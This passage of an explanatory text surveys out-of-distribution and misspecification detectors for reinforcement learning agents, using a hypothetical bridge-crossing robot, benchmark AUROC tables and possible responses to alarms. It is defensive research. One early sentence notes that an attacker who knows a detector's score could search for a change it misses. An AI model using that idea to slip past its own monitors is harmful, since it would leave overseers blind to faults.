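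A change that the test misses can harm an agent that uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose the robot monitors only whether its travel time fits its load. If every load becomes a full one, the times still fit and the test detects nothing, but a full load makes a collapse ten times as likely. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests mixing in a score that measures how unusual the whole observation is, which detects this shift, or running several tests with a stricter threshold for each. Neither method detects every possible change, and an attacker who knows the score could look for one that it misses.

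When a reinforcement learning agent changes its policy, it also changes the data it collects, so the data stop being exchangeable even if the environment stays the same. To avoid false alarms from policy changes, the agent has to test the distribution of the next state given the current state and action.

### Detectors for trained agents

Researchers have tested many such detectors on agents in simulators, usually by training a policy, changing something during a run and recording the detector's score at each step. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a step after the change gets a higher score than a normal step. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

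Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, trained five neural networks to reconstruct each next state and treated large errors as the sign of a change. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four environments. Half of the episodes were unchanged, and the rest had random disturbances to the actions or altered physics, such as different gravity. The AUROC for these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81. Prashant and colleagues say that their threshold guarantees a chosen detection rate, though with many false alarms. But they set the threshold using errors from the unchanged environment, which can only determine how often it flags normal steps, so a change that produces small errors would still go undetected.

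A detector's score need not reflect how harmful a change is. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two numbers per sensor, the mean of the last ten readings and the similarity of the newest reading to the others. On a pole-balancing task and two robot arms, with 100 test episodes, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.96. In the tests with correlated noise, the AUROC averaged about 0.79 for noise that reduced the agent's reward by 1% and 0.82 for noise that reduced it by 50%.

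*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon lander. Each fault began a third of the way into an episode, which left at most 334 steps to find it. The table shows some of the faults, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC for it. The false-alarm column is the share of normal steps that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses a separate threshold, set in advance on normal data.

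| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement too large | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements grow slowly too large | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 (no alarm) |

The detectors found sensor faults easily but had trouble with faults in the dynamics, which are the ones that put the true environment outside an uncertainty set. A high AUROC also didn't guarantee an early alarm. The detector in the last three rows had the best average AUROC of the eight, but it rarely raised an alarm in time because its threshold was the highest score it had given to normal data.

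The benchmark also exposed a flaw in how people evaluate detectors. Many detectors' scores rise during a normal episode, so comparing late steps with early ones gives a detector credit for tracking elapsed time. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 by that method, but 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run.

A later study by the same team, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), used the stricter comparison for 15 detectors in six environments, with ten trained policies in each. The team's best detector, ACTI, compares how well two learned models predict each step forward and backward in time. It had an AUROC of 0.958 and an average delay of 11 steps, and at 95% detection it flagged 12.8% of normal steps. A simpler version that only predicts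 forward did about as well and raised its alarms sooner, and the team recommends it.

The headline figure comes from the four faults that could be calibrated in all six environments. Three of these alter only the recorded observations, and the fourth is a stuck control. Changes in the dynamics could be calibrated only in some environments. When the change depended on a single action, ACTI reached about 0.90 in a video game, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on a task with a swinging two-part arm.

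The false-alarm rates are also hard to compare with Ville's 5%. In the later study, the threshold that gave the 11-step delay flagged about 5% of normal steps, so a normal episode of 1,000 steps has about 50 false alarms. The betting test has at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm over the agent's lifetime, which is partly why its delays are longer.

### Errors that leave no evidence

All these methods need observations that would come out differently if the model were wrong. A robot that takes the long road every day gets none about the shortcut, so the gambler's wealth stays at 1 whether the robot's set is too optimistic or too pessimistic about the bridge. A fixed dataset can also lack the observations needed. If its records all come from dry weather, a model of the dry bridge fits them perfectly and passes a predictive check. The robot can't find the error until it crosses in the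 rain.

If the first collapse destroys the robot, no alarm can come in time. Before that collapse the robot sees only safe crossings, each of which lowers the wealth by about 7% and so counts in favor of the model. At $p=0.10$ the robot has a 35% chance of ten safe crossings in a row. A bolder gambler could bet everything on a collapse at the first crossing. A collapse would then multiply the wealth by 33, enough for an alarm, but the robot would already be destroyed.

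A hidden feature can also leave the observed averages unchanged, as the weather does for a robot that crosses once a day in ordinary weather. No test on its crossings can then reveal the error until the mix of wet and dry days changes. In a wet season, the best betting test against $p=0.01$ takes about 21 crossings to reach odds of 20 to 1. The robot could also eventually use its own trips to tell apart the two towns with identical files, because its crossings in the second town fail at a rate of 0.05 instead of the recorded 0.01. Reaching the same odds there takes about 73 crossings.

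### What to do after an alarm

How much evidence the robot waits for should depend on how much reward it would lose by responding. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 cuts the crossings needed at $p=0.10$ from 57 to about 30, which saves about 18 in reward, but it raises the bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm from 5% to 20%. If the response is to take the long road, a false alarm on a bridge with $p=0.01$ reduces reward by 0.29 on every later trip.

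After an alarm, the robot can widen its set and carry on. Suppose the alarm comes after six collapses in 57 crossings. A confidence sequence with the evenly spread bets then extends to $p\approx0.28$, the shortcut scores about −2.1, and the robot takes the long road. An ordinary 95% interval would not be reliable here, because the alarm goes off when collapses happen to have bunched up. Widening assumes that the set had the right form and was only too small. It doesn't help if $p$ keeps rising, or if the missing outcome is debris on a boat that the model has no state for. The robot can learn little from the alarm about which of these is the case. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed posterior predictive check may give the modeler little guidance on how to build a better model.

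An agent can fall back to a known policy without knowing what went wrong, but this assumes that the problem hasn't affected that policy. The long road is worth 0.6 if only the bridge has changed, and perhaps much less if the cause is a flood. The robot must also be able to reach the long road, which it can't do from halfway across the bridge. The switch is hard to reverse, because the robot can't learn from trips on the long road that the alarm was false or that someone has repaired the bridge.

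Handing over to a mentor works if the mentor is available in time and understands the new situation. A driver who can see the rain has the information the robot lacks, but one who has only crossed in dry weather may make the robot's mistake. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its own hypotheses to decide whether to ask, and it never asked when these were 0.01 and 0.5. A separate test of fit can trigger the request even when crossing looks best under every hypothesis. The mentor is also unlikely to keep answering if the detector flags 50 normal steps in every episode.

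Stopping helps only if the agent has a safe place to stop. In the experiments of Prashant and colleagues, an alarm ended the episode. Aljaafari and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks itself or returns control to the driver. The robot loses 0.6 per trip by waiting at the fork, but stopping on the bridge could be worse than finishing the crossing. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller as possible responses, but their benchmark measures only detection, so it doesn't show whether any of these would have saved the lander.
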